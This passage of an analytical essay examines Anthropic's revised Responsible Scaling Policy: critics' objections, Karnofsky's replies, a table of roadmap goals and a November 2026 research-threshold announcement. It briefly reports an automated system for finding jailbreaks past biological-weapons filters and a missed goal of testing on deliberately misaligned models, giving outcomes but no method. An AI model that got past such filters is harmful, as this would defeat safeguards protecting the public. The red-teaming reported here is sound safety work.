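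Karnofsky's team wrote the roadmap by asking who would have to help with each goal and whether those people thought it could be done. This is a good way to get their agreement, but it also gives the people bound by a goal a say in how demanding it is. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and so is "grading its own homework". The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust, but nobody outside the company's structure can refuse them. NASA's software teams, by contrast, need consent from officials outside the project.

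Critics also object that Anthropic removed the strongest consequence in its policy, the promise to pause. Williams and Freund think this makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They doubt that a risk report admitting to high risk would attract the same scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, as breaking that promise would have. Anthropic also used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

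In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and advises readers to plan accordingly. He thinks the parts that matter most are the risk reports, the roadmap and the points where senior figures can veto a big advance. He doesn't think the policy reflects the dangers of powerful AI, especially those of AI that automates research.

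Habryka considers the change a broken promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that he should hold it to the thresholds. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom he quoted, replied that he had only been correcting a claim that the policy didn't state when the company would pause. The policy did state this, and Anthropic later changed it. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy under a clause that allows it to, and shares them.

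Habryka has the stronger argument. People ask whether a company has committed to something because they want to know what it will do, and they can infer much less from a promise that the company can withdraw. Karnofsky partly agrees, accepting that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause on its own. But he says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies and that the escape clause had always been there. He also denies that the company can change the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took him about a year.

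He has answers to the other objections too:

- **Other companies may copy the weaker promise.** He thinks a company that doesn't care about safety would have abandoned its pause commitment as soon as it became costly, and that it is better for this to come out early.
- **A company could publish a roadmap full of easy goals.** He agrees that the text doesn't prevent this. He expects outsiders to compare companies' actual reports and goals, which would put pressure on the weak ones.
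- **Outside review comes too late.** He says that there is little experience with it, that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage, and that suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find. But he would ideally have set the threshold somewhat lower, and says it is where it is partly because his team ran out of time.

The second answer depends heavily on employees who take the policy seriously. Karnofsky says these policies work mostly because some people at a company do, and he isn't trying to write one that would improve a company where nobody does. Without such employees, a flexible policy can be ignored, as data scientists ignored their templates in the responsible-AI programme.

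Williams and Freund were fairly negative at first but became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they would rather it state honestly what it will do than make a commitment it would later evade. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other leading company publishes in such a structured way. But they think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

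### How the roadmap goals have fared

Anthropic had reported on seven goals by 19 October 2026. The table combines Anthropic's current roadmap with the archive of earlier goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
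| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met |
| Plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Broadly met by the later date |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
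| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal produced the strongest result. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its biological weapons filters, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It tested its automated system in 24 comparisons, using eight questions against each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other, and it took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for people. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and hasn't yet published the details, but it had set the test in advance and finished almost three months early.

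Some other goals were much easier. The first two required the company to write an internal report and choose some projects. It then decided not to set a new public goal on data retention, because it thought internal processes would provide enough pressure. That may be right, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the work gets done on time.

Anthropic postponed the plan for a secure environment so staff could work on a long list of ordinary security improvements. This is the kind of flexibility Karnofsky wanted, since he thought the old policy had led the company to neglect that work. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on those improvements, which aren't due until July 2027. The finished work also included little on physical security, although it was part of the original goal.

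Anthropic did worst on its goal for the constitution, the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company had promised to test its own methods thoroughly on deliberately misaligned models, but later reported that it had not done this "as extensively as we had intended". It also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. But the check was meant to catch serious conflicts, which may be rare, and a short trial could easily miss them.

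Anthropic calls this goal "retired", although it acknowledges missing part of it. The company is still deciding on a replacement, and the roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, one of its four main areas. Anthropic had said it would try not to lower its goals just because it couldn't carry them out. It hasn't said that this happened here, and the published explanation isn't detailed enough to tell.

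### A threshold and a delay

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research, the kind of announcement Karnofsky had said the old policy discouraged. The threshold covers AI that plausibly helps double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from an amended share prospectus dated 10 November. The company based its decision on the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't reached the threshold.

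This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that people assess risk more honestly when the answer doesn't force them to stop. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such findings, and the doubling may simply have become hard to deny. The announcement also shows what the critics feared. Under the old policy, a similar finding would have required much stronger security or a pause. Now it mainly triggers plans such as keeping complete, monitored records of AI development, which the roadmap doesn't expect until January 2027. It may not even require an outside review, since that rule applies to a particular model that has crossed the threshold.

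Three weeks later, Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay is six weeks and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, may extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

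So a company can hold back a model even when no rule requires it. But Amodei will also judge whether the progress is satisfactory, and the delay applies to general release, while the 2023 commitment also covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he proposes laws to slow the industry down.

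### Buy-in, competition and politics

Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws. Anthropic's official explanation puts more weight on competition and politics. The company argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also notes that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

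These causes probably explain different parts of the change. Staff agreement explains the design of the roadmap, with its specific tasks and attention to who would do them. It explains the end of the pause commitment much less well, because Anthropic could have adopted the same roadmap and kept the commitment. Karnofsky says keeping both would have given staff conflicting priorities, but he also accepts that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry did the same. The company kept a duty to delay when it has a clear lead or its competitors are equally careful, which suggests that competition was the main obstacle. Politics made the problem worse, since a law binding everyone would have removed much of the disadvantage.

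This case therefore does not prove that engineers' objections weaken safety rules. Anthropic's leaders might have dropped the pause even if the workforce had fully supported the old policy.

Nearly all the evidence about what happened inside Anthropic comes from Anthropic. Karnofsky was defending a policy he had led, and he gives no figures for how much time staff wasted or how often they followed a rule's wording but ignored its purpose. Habryka's account covers what employees told him, which helps in judging the company's promises but reveals little about employees' daily work. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. If they can publish what they see, they could report whether staff treat the roadmap goals as seriously as they treated ASL-3.
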